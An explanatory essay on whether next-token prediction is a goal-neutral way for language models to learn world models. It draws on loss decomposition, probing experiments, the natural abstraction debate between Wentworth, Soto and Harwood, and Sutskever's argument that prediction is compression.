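# Whether Next-Token Prediction Is a Goal-Neutral Objective for Learning World Models

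## What next-token training optimises, and what "goal-neutral" means

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to give high probabilities to the pieces that actually came next. Nobody specifies what the predictions are for, and some researchers conclude that the task has no built-in purpose. They argue that to predict everything people write, a model must learn about whatever made them write it, and that this knowledge should then serve any use. Others reply that three things still give the task a purpose: how common different texts are, what the model has to predict, and how training scores its errors. Both positions depend on exactly what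 training minimises.

### Tokens, pretraining and log loss

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

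The text in the corpus continues with "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, so the penalty is −log₂(0.44), or about 1.18 bits. Had the text continued with "that", the penalty would have been about 3.64 bits. It would have been zero if the model had been certain of the right token. This penalty is called the log loss, or cross-entropy. Training averages it over all the positions in a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. At each position, the model predicts from the real preceding text, whatever it guessed earlier.

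Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs this loop over a vast corpus, much of it from the web. Jurafsky and Martin describe C4, a filtered web corpus of 156 billion tokens that seems to be largely patents, Wikipedia and news sites, and Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. They also show how much a model might learn from the task. The loss rewards some arithmetic when the model has to complete "The square root of 4 is", and it rewards an association between professors and men when "The professor said that" is repeatedly followed by "he". It does not distinguish facts about numbers from the habits of writers.

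The probability a model gives a whole document is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, conditional on the text before it. The log losses along a document therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the document's probability under the model, so a perfect next-token predictor is also a perfect predictor of whole documents. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls the objective "inherently local" because it predicts only one token at a time. This locality can only affect what imperfect predictors learn, but that includes every real model.

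### The loss as entropy plus KL divergence

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) starts from the fact that a model able to represent any function would get the lowest loss on its training corpus by matching the corpus's next-token frequencies. If "all" follows a given context in 44% of its occurrences, the model would give "all" a probability of 0.44. These frequencies are undefined for contexts that never occur in the corpus, and most long contexts occur only once. Since a useful model must predict new text, theorists compare it with the true distribution from which the corpus was sampled.

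Call the true next-token probabilities in a context *p* and the model's probabilities *q*. The expected log loss in that context is the average of −log *q*, taken over the tokens that *p* generates. Writing *q* as *p* times *q*/*p* splits this into two parts. One is the average of −log *p*, the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The other is the average of log(*p*/*q*), the KL divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting with *q* when the truth is *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, carry out this step for every context length and obtain, in substance:

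average loss = entropy of the text + Σ (frequency of context) × (KL divergence in that context)

Training can reduce only the second term, the excess loss, because the entropy term does not depend on the model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020) fits a constant floor to training curves and argues that, under plausible assumptions, the floor estimates the entropy and the remaining loss approximates the KL divergence.

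The frequencies in the formula come from the corpus. Suppose, for example, that a corpus consists of weather entries from a coastal town and a desert town, with 99 coastal entries for every desert entry. The next word is "rain" in 90% of coastal entries and "dry" in the other 10%, and these proportions are reversed in the desert entries. The entropy is about 0.47 bits in both contexts, so it does not affect the comparison.

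One imperfect predictor, the coast-only predictor, gives a 90% chance of rain everywhere, which is correct for the coast but far too high for the desert. Another, the two-town predictor, is correct for the desert but gives the coast an 80% chance of rain instead of 90%.

| Predictor | Excess loss, coast | Excess loss, desert | Average with 1% desert entries | Average with 50% desert entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
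| Coast-only | 0 | 2.54 bits | 0.025 bits | 1.27 bits |
| Two-town | 0.053 bits | 0 | 0.052 bits | 0.026 bits |

The predictor that does not account for deserts being dry scores better on the current corpus. The ranking reverses once desert entries make up more than about 2% of the corpus. The weather and the loss function are the same in the last two columns.

The skew in the data is also part of the objective, because a model is trained only on the loss computed over its data. Dropping, duplicating or filtering documents therefore changes the objective just as rewriting the formula would, and developers do this routinely. Jurafsky and Martin note that quality filters often favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and particular websites, and that authors from the US and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models this weighting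 in simplified form, with the excess loss as a sum over learnable patterns, each weighted by its frequency, and a long tail of increasingly rare patterns. Whether this weighting counts as a goal is a separate question.

The weights would stop mattering if a model could bring the KL divergence to zero everywhere. A predictor that was right about both towns would beat both of the predictors above, at any mixture short of 100%. Models fall short of this because they have limited training data and limited capacity, meaning how much a model of a given size can store and compute. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a law in which the scarcer of the two determines how much excess loss remains. Cagnetta and colleagues explain the data limit by arguing that a model can use a link between distant tokens only once the corpus is large enough for the link to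 stand out from sampling noise, so the usable stretch of past text grows with the corpus. Their predicted rates of improvement matched small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

Izzo found that next-token training fits the corpus unevenly. The study compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with exact counts from their training corpus, using a sample balanced by context length and frequency. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly in 20% of the sample, but a long tail of contexts showed large gaps. The average loss fell smoothly, which hid this variation. Predictions after a single token stayed mediocre, possibly because those positions contribute little to the total loss.

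Corpus frequency alone doesn't explain the models' errors, because they also did badly on some very common contexts with many plausible continuations. A narrow output layer doesn't explain these errors either, since an unconstrained approximation of the same kind of narrow form fitted the sampled counts far better than any of the models did. But that comparison covered only about 84,000 contexts, while training involved some 300 billion predictions, so it may make the approximation look better than it is.

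### What counts as a world model

A model can therefore have a low average loss without having learned about the desert. The hope behind the goal-neutral view is that a good predictor has learned a world model rather than just well-fitted averages. A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever produced the data, and it can be used for questions beyond the training task.

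Definitions of "world model" vary widely, and some make the question trivial. *From Tokens to States* (2026) proves that every language model fits a standard formal definition from planning research. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition rule appends that token. This is correct, but it covers only the text, not what the text is about. Perfect prediction does not guarantee a world model either. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a look-up table could predict every position in noughts and crosses, and that calling it a model of the game seems unhelpful.

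Their own definition is roughly that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To rule out trivial cases, they also require that the state be harder to recover from the raw input and not already contained in the output. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the experimenters fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at another value it wrote hostile ones.

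Representations also differ in which questions they can be used to answer. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* presents a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A look-up table contains only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, an orrery (a moving mechanical model) also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Whether a model has a world model therefore depends on what the model is expected to do with it.

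Researchers test for at least three different things, and success at one does not imply success at another.

The most common test is whether the state can be read from the activations. Llama-2, Meta's language model, passes this test for geography, since a linear function of its activations recovers the rough coordinates of cities. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applies the same test to static word vectors, which only compress the record of which words appear near which others. These vectors accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places, against 88 to 91% for Llama-2, whose advantage was mostly in placing things in the right country. Because word vectors partly pass too, the test alone cannot show whether a model has an internal map or a rich set of word associations.

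Another test is whether the model uses the state on new tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk over a hidden grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words. The models' activations came to mirror the grid. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked for the next case. Even on the smallest grid, with one-step and two-step rules, the open models reached only about 40% accuracy. Some models passed 75% when the grid was described in words, so they could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" when an observer can decode it but the model does not use it.

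The most demanding test is whether the model applies the rules to unseen cases. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a model on directions through Manhattan, and it gave nearly perfect routes between any two points. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, Quanta Magazine reports, its performance collapsed, although someone with a street map would have found a detour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) combines this test with new tasks. The paper's model predicted planetary orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen, but after further training on a few examples of gravitational force, its answers did not follow Newton's law.

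These experiments used particular models and often artificial data, and none establishes what the largest systems do. But they show why people who disagree about world models are so often making claims about different things.

### Three meanings of "goal-neutral"

An objective is goal-neutral if what it makes a model learn does not favour some later uses or questions over others. Three questions about goal-neutrality are easy to confuse, and the example of the two towns helps to distinguish them.

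Log loss penalises every departure from the true probability, whatever threshold people use when they act on the forecast. Suppose a walker on the coast takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%, and a farmer skips watering only when it exceeds 85%. The true chance is 90%, so the two-town predictor's 80% leads the walker to the right decision and the farmer to the wrong one. A loss that counted only whether the likelier outcome was ranked first would treat forecasts of 51% and 90% as equally good. The mathematical guarantees that log loss penalises every such departure are the best case for calling it neutral.

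The loss is neutral between the walker and the farmer, but evidently not between the coast and the desert. The coast-only predictor has the lower loss, even though it gives a terrible answer to a traveller who asks about the desert. Some questions also fall outside what the tokens record. The corpus contains "rain" and "dry" but no rainfall in millimetres, so knowing the millimetres lowers the loss only where it helps to predict one of those two words.

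Whether the trained system itself has goals is a separate question. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although people doing arithmetic are thinking about neither. Likewise, a system shaped by prediction need not be thinking about prediction. The post *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* discusses a related property of the trained system, which is having no default incentive to act on the world. A neutral objective could still produce a system that imitates ambitious people, because they wrote some of the text it learns from, and an objective that is far from neutral could produce a system with no aims.

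Only the questions about decisions and about contexts are relevant to whether next-token prediction is a goal-neutral way to learn a world model. Whether the resulting system wants anything is a separate dispute.

The question concerns the pretraining objective, not the whole training of a deployed chatbot. After pretraining, developers tune a model on instructions paired with good responses, then shape its behaviour further with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also lists "mid-training" among the methods for turning a next-token predictor into something useful. These later stages have explicit goals. Izzo still considers the pretraining objective the source of many of the final model's capabilities, citing 2025 evidence that common forms of later training mostly make good answers more frequent.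 When a deployed model passes or fails a test, the cause may therefore lie in either phase of its training.

Those who call next-token prediction goal-neutral argue that predicting human text well enough requires a model of the world that produced it, whatever questions people later ask. Their opponents argue that no real language model predicts all human text that well, and that the parts of the world it gets right depend on the corpus frequencies, the choice of tokens as targets and the loss.

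## The dispute over whether abstractions depend on goals

The argument about next-token prediction rests on a more general one about models of any kind. A model smaller than the world has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out seems to depend on its purpose. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks this dependence is mostly an illusion. He argues that the world largely determines which summaries of it are useful, so minds with very different goals will arrive at the same ones. If he is right, an implicit goal in the training objective would matter much less, because any sufficiently demanding goal would lead to much the same world model.

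### Which questions an abstraction answers

*What is Abstraction?* (Wentworth, 2019) defines an abstraction as a model that throws away detail but still gives reliable predictions about some aspects of the thing modelled. A street map of New York omits potholes and water mains but still shows the shortest walk from Times Square to Central Park. The pressure of a gas can be predicted from a few numbers, such as the average energy and the number of particles, without the positions of all the molecules.

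Wentworth defines abstraction relative to a list of questions, or "queries". The best abstraction for a given list keeps exactly the information that bears on those queries. This makes abstraction depend entirely on purposes, since somebody has to write the list. Wentworth noticed that the definition is also too loose, because anything is a good map of anything else if the list contains only the questions that the map happens to answer. He addresses this by pointing out that answering any of the queries in some very large sets requires roughly the same information. For instance, answering almost any question about the later large-scale behaviour of a gas requires the same few numbers. He calls such summaries natural abstractions, and he holds that the physical system determines what they are.

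A commenter on the essay objected that which information to discard always depends on what people want, as when music formats drop sounds that people can't hear. The commenter also invented a concept, DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a number computed by scrambling the string) is prime, which is useless to almost everyone but indispensable to someone who wants as many such strings as possible. Wentworth called the point technically true but less important than it looks, because writing DNA as a string of four symbols serves a huge range of goals and the hash serves very few. On this view, naturalness is a matter of degree, measured by how many goals a summary serves.

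Interviewed by Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

1. Many kinds of minds that come out of a selection process, such as evolution or training, will converge on roughly the same abstractions.
2. These are mostly the abstractions that humans already use.
3. They consist mostly of information that is relevant at a distance.

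Some mathematics supports the third claim. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, noise destroys most information as it spreads, and only information preserved almost perfectly along the way can affect distant things. An agent that wants to affect them must therefore do so through that information, whatever its goals are.

Wentworth also points to babies, who learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so finding the right one by brute force would take around 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must start with a much shorter list of candidate concepts. This is good evidence that humans share such a list, but weaker evidence that the list comes from the world, because babies and their parents also have similar brains.

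### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. The post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) illustrates the kind that interests Wentworth. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and Bob adds random purple lines of his own. Only the green lines in Alice's picture help predict Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define the idea for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

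- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to recover the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The green lines meet both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets them too. A thermometer would give the same reading in two separate regions, and once an observer knows the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region provides no further information about those in the other.

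The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each satisfying mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. This is because Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Alice's latent, since each variable alone determines it. Conversely, if Alice's latent can be recovered from any latent Bob might choose, it must be natural. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, or he could choose X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

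The result allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips of that coin. The second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

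This guarantees that one agent's concept can be translated into another's, but the hypothesis needs more than that. If Bob memorises every molecule in X₁, his memory determines the temperature, but he may never single it out or use it. The temperature would then be as inert as the hidden grids that Lepori and colleagues decoded from language models. Wentworth and Lorell support the claim that minds will use natural latents with an intuition and with measured convergence between trained networks. The intuition is that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep it. Wentworth told Filan that optimal behaviour alone does not force a system to use natural latents, since it could encrypt its inputs, carry what looks like noise and decrypt it at the end.

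The theorem has other limits. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. A world model also needs both variables and the laws relating them. According to *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, the theory may identify the variables that belong in a gas law, but it doesn't supply the law.

### Pressure and the position of one particle

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob are predicting the same things. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asked Wentworth what happens when they care about different things. Someone who cares about pressure would group the possible states of a gas by pressure, while someone who cares only where one particular particle is would group them by that particle's position. The two groupings are unrelated. All particles are alike with respect to pressure, so knowing the pressure doesn't help to locate the particle. Pressure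 would then look natural only to creatures that care about large-scale patterns.

Wentworth replied that the particle-watcher would end up with the same summary anyway, because each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the particles' motion. If each collision multiplied it tenfold, for example, an observer who knew a particle's position to a billionth of the box's width would lose track of it after nine collisions, and measurements a billion times finer would let the observer track it for only nine more. After that, the best available forecast of the particle's position comes from pressure, volume and temperature. He allowed an exception for someone who wants a very fine digit of the particle's position. No summary predicts that digit better than a blind guess, so that person has no use for any abstraction.

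Soto then restated the position. An observer's senses determine which states it can tell apart, and a natural abstraction is a good summary of those distinctions, so observers with different senses could have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but he maintains in *The Plan* that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all summarise the gas by its energy, particle count and volume, because no real observer knows the starting state exactly. Both claims can be true if chaos makes any realistic difference in senses irrelevant.

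In a gas, which details can be discarded does not depend on anyone's goals, but a gas is about the most favourable example for this view. The details of a city last for decades. Someone who cares about one doorway can track it for years, and a street map that omits doorways won't help them. Where the world preserves detail, the choice of what to discard depends on a person's goals.

### Four dependences and the pixel game

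Alfred Harwood pressed this further. Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two systems share abstractions, the cause is almost entirely the similarity of the systems. They have to be alike in four respects:

- **Senses.** A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", however long it explores.
- **Environment.** An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, who has never met a laptop, has no concept of one.
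- **Constraints.** A tarantula could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history without acquiring the concept "Bulgaria", because it lacks the hardware.
- **Utility**, meaning what the system is trying to achieve. Mice recognise the vibrations of an approaching cat, and bees recognise the dance that tells them where flowers are. Humans don't naturally form either concept, because neither is any use to them.

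Defenders of the hypothesis can dismiss the first two, since nobody expects a mind to summarise what it has never observed. Harwood invented a game to isolate the others. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each randomly black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player receives a score and the board resets.

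Player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. One perfect strategy is a look-up table with separate instructions for each of the 36 squares. If training penalises long programs, it favours a shorter strategy, which is to make squares in the top half black and squares in the bottom half white. The length penalty has then produced two abstractions, "top half" and "bottom half".

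Player B sees the same board under the same pressure, but gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. The short program for B uses "rim" and "middle" but not halves. Dividing one board both ways, into halves and into rim and middle, gives four regions.

| Region | Squares | Colour A wants | Colour B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, middle | 8 | Black | Black |
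| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Bottom half, middle | 8 | White | Black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |

The players agree on 18 of the 36 squares, so a board that is perfect for A scores 18 points under B's rule, the average for a random board. A's concepts also give no information about B's, because 10 of the 18 squares in each half are on the rim, and knowing a square's half therefore doesn't change the odds that it is on the rim. Soto described the same relation between pressure and the position of a particle, but here there is no chaos to make the two players use a common summary. Harwood concludes that with all these conditions attached, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

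### Goals learned late

In the comments under Harwood's essay, Wentworth accepted that systems must share an environment, but not that they must share constraints or goals. He wrote that if capable systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He does require that the goals and constraints reward fairly general-purpose capability and that the system attain it. Systems with very different senses then just need more capability to converge. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they acquired both concepts as their science improved.

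By this standard, the pixel game is not a counterexample, because the two-region program already scores 36 and nothing rewards the player for learning more. Another commenter proposed putting both players on one board, where each would have to anticipate the other's moves. A would then have a reason to learn "rim" and "middle", because B's goal would be part of A's environment.

Wentworth also claims that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set. Weaker or narrower agents use only some of them, not endless slight variations on them. An agent could avoid the set altogether, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but it would need exponentially more computation or data.

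Wentworth replied to Soto that an agent with one particular goal can have reason to want general-purpose capability, because many agents find out late what they need to do. In a game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, a sensible player spends the early stages gathering information and building tools that would help with almost any condition.

The formal basis is a theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021). An agent receives some data, stores a summary of it, and then receives further data that determines which "game" it is playing, meaning which choices will be rewarded. If two sets of early data imply the same probabilities for the state of the world, the best response is the same in every game, and an agent that needs to keep its memory small should not store the difference between them. If they imply different probabilities, and these call for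 different choices in at least one possible game, the agent has to store the difference. The smallest sufficient memory therefore contains exactly the probabilities of the world's states given the early data. The theorem requires optimal decisions, data that arrives in stages, pressure to keep memory small, and a set of possible games varied enough that every such difference changes the best choice in at least one of them.

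Harwood's board shows how much depends on the last condition. Suppose a player glimpses the board, stores a summary, then hears the scoring rule and must state the score. If the rule is sure to be A's, a single number between 0 and 36 is enough. If it could be A's or B's, two numbers are enough. If it could be any pattern of black and white, the player has to remember the colours of all 36 squares. That memory doesn't depend on a goal, but it isn't an abstraction, because the player has discarded nothing. Not knowing the goal in advance produces a compact model of the world only where most of the detail has already become useless for every goal, as in a gas.

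A commenter on Soto's post raised a related objection, that realistic situations may contain an enormous number of equally valid natural abstractions, at many levels of detail, and a bounded agent will learn only the tiny subset that helps with what it is doing. Two agents that could in principle benefit from the same concepts might therefore never learn the same ones. Wentworth's answer is that a general intelligence can learn nearly any natural abstraction when it needs to. But the commenter pointed out that a new concept often depends on many simpler ones, which a bounded agent may not have time to learn. Humans did come to understand the bees' dance, as Harwood notes, but only after years of deliberate study.

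I find the objection from bounded agents hard to dismiss, and Wentworth's own account of weaker agents grants most of it.

### Why a text predictor looks like the test case

Harwood's players want the board to look a certain way, but a next-token predictor's loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to tokens. Whether the top half of the board is black does not itself affect that loss, although representing it can help the predictor when the training text describes the board accurately. The predictor therefore seems to have no utility function over the world. If different goals lead to different abstractions, it should come closer than any player to learning the world's own abstractions. Harwood's other three conditions still apply to it. Its only sense is text, its environment is a corpus (which might contain the records of only one player's games), and its capacity is limited.

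The predictor's situation also resembles the one in the late-goals argument, because later text determines which information is useful after the model has already encoded the earlier text in memory. A model reading the opening of a detective story cannot tell whether the ending will depend on a train timetable, a motive or a dose of poison, so it does better to keep track of all three. For the theorem to apply, though, later text would have to be varied enough to make every relevant difference matter for prediction, and the model would have to be close to optimal at predicting all of it, including kinds of continuation that are rare in the corpus.

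## The case that predicting text requires modelling what produced it

Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, used the example of a detective novel to argue that next-token prediction teaches a model about the world. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The novel has a complicated plot, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit. The model has to predict the next word, which is the name (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever argued that a model can only get better at this by understanding more of the story. For example, a model that kept track of the timetable, the motive and the poison would be well placed to predict the name.

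### Text as a projection or a shadow

Sutskever argued that a next-word predictor has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress the statistical correlations in text really well. He granted that it seems to learn only those correlations. He called text a "projection of the world" and said that the more accurately a network predicts, the more of the world it recovers, including people's hopes and motives. He said the later stages of training teach the model how to behave but don't give it new knowledge.

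Later that month Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People act as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would learn about those too. He thought it might then surpass the people it learned from, by working out what someone wiser than any of them would do.

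In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, credited Sutskever with the idea that a text predictor learns to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". He argued that the task keeps getting harder beyond the level of the cleverest person who ever wrote anything online, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

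In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor sees the product first and has to factorise it, which becomes very hard as the numbers grow. His other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it was computed from. Anyone can compute a hash from a text, but predicting the text from the hash requires breaking the hash function.

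He also pointed to more ordinary cases. A person can make a mistake without understanding why, but predicting which mistake they will make requires a good enough model of that person. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in an experiment, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict.

Some commenters objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One noted that the tasks people face also leave room for performance beyond human ability, since cleverer people do them better. Defenders replied that he meant only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. The objections don't refute that narrower claim, but a model may never acquire an ability that training would reward.

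### Compression and Solomonoff induction

Sutskever talks about compression because a predictor can be turned into a compressor. An encoder gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, so each token's code is about as many bits long as its log loss. A model's total log loss on a text is therefore about the length of the compressed text. Sutskever said that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". His evidence was the Amazon review network, which had a neuron for the reviewer's mood.

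However, the compressed file can't be decoded without the model, and the log loss doesn't count the model's size. A huge look-up table could compress its own training corpus to almost nothing without modelling anything about the world. Any pressure towards compact explanations has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's limited capacity or the way training searches for solutions.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal predictor that does count the length of explanations. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives its definition. Take every program *p* that would output a text beginning with the observed text *x*, and give it a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits:

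M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

Solomonoff's method gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts what comes next by comparing the total weight of the programs that continue the text in each possible way. M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the text *x*. If a computer could simulate a source that produces *x* with probability μ(x), there is a positive constant *c* such that M(x) is at least *c* × μ(x) for every *x*. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most log₂(1/*c*) bits more than that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities, however long the text is.

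The constant depends mostly on the length of the shortest program that describes the source. If that program is a million bits long, the total excess loss is at most about a million bits, which averages a millionth of a bit per token over a trillion tokens.

This is the strongest theoretical support for Sutskever's view, but there are two gaps between it and a language model. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because no algorithm can determine which programs will eventually output the text. The guarantee also covers only the probabilities of texts. If two worlds would produce the same texts with the same probabilities, even this ideal predictor can't tell them apart, except by favouring the one with the shorter description.

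Miessler (2026), in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, endorses Sutskever's argument partly on the strength of his authority. A better way to judge it is to separate the premises it needs:

1. Text depends on states of the world.
2. A predictor that ignores one of these dependences pays extra loss.
3. The cheapest way to capture many dependences is to represent the cause they share.
4. Training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss for models to do this.

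### What text leaves undetermined

Few people dispute that text depends on the world, but different states of the world can lead to the same text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two people talking. They argued that the octopus could never learn what the words mean, because it never sees the world the speakers share.

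Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, stated the dispute mathematically. They generously assumed that the learner could query an oracle to find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Real text contains hints of this kind, such as programmers' tests stating that two pieces of code should give the same result.

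If every expression means the same thing wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the first string that the oracle marks as equal to it. Two expressions with the same label have the same meaning.

The method fails when meanings vary with context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of tiny programming languages that differ only in a secret number *m*, which they compare to a cryptographic key. A program in one of these languages checks whether some number *n* is less than *m*. Suppose a learner tries values of *n* up to 1,000 and the answer is always "true". The secret number could be 1,001 or infinite. Whenever the learner stops, some finite *m* fits everything it has seen but would make its conclusion wrong.

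The proof, however, requires the learner to be right in every context, including those with numbers far larger than any it has seen. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *m* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. The proof also does not cover natural languages. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that the learner is right in every context, but it is compatible with a learner that is right about nearly everything people write.

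Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, allow for approximate success. They ask how often any system could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Write *M* for the meaning, *U* for the utterance and *C* for the context, which includes the setting and the earlier conversation. Then:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words. The right side splits this into the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the context and the uncertainty that the context would remove. A system that sees only the words has both kinds of uncertainty. Cheng and Cotterell use this to derive a limit on accuracy that no amount of training text can raise.

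One test used 904,996 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a line such as "have gum?" leaves out who is supposed to have the gum, and 20.3% of the lines had no pronoun. The best achievable accuracy at identifying the right pronoun was about 93% across all lines. A simple rule, which read off the pronoun when there was one and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85%. Decoders trained on the activations of six models did little better than the rule. The rule gets only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, compared with a ceiling of about two-thirds.

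The models were given each subtitle on its own, though, and had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. A next-token predictor usually has the preceding text too, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context and which often shows who is speaking to whom. The result still applies to anything the whole document leaves out, such as a glance between two characters.

Sutskever answered a similar objection about colours. A text-only network has never seen light, but it can learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because visual information slowly leaks into text. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, while a network can read trillions, and he described the relation between text and vision as an "exchange rate".

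Cheng and Cotterell also tested colour words, using 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player described one of three coloured chips to another. "Darkish red" was enough to pick out the right chip, but it didn't specify the exact shade. The ceiling for recovering the colour to within a set tolerance was 70%, and no model exceeded it. This is consistent with Sutskever's example, since a model can learn how colours relate in general without knowing which shade one speaker had in mind.

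When the text is ambiguous, the best predictor spreads its probability over the causes that fit. Premise 1 therefore supports learning only those differences in the world that show up in text. Later sections discuss whether real models spread their probability this way.

### What it costs to ignore a cause

Premise 2 is true by definition if "dependence" means that knowing the cause would improve the forecast. The extra loss from ignoring the cause equals the average number of bits by which it would improve the prediction of the next token, given everything else the predictor uses. This is zero if the cause wouldn't improve the prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sequence in which each token depends only on the one before it. A perfect predictor of that sequence can ignore everything before the latest token.

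The penalty for not modelling what produced the text can also be very small. If eight suspects are equally likely, a reader with no idea who did it loses 3 bits on the murderer's name. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that loss is 0.00003 bits per token. Training on the average loss therefore does almost nothing to teach a model to solve the crime if the solution affects only that one word.

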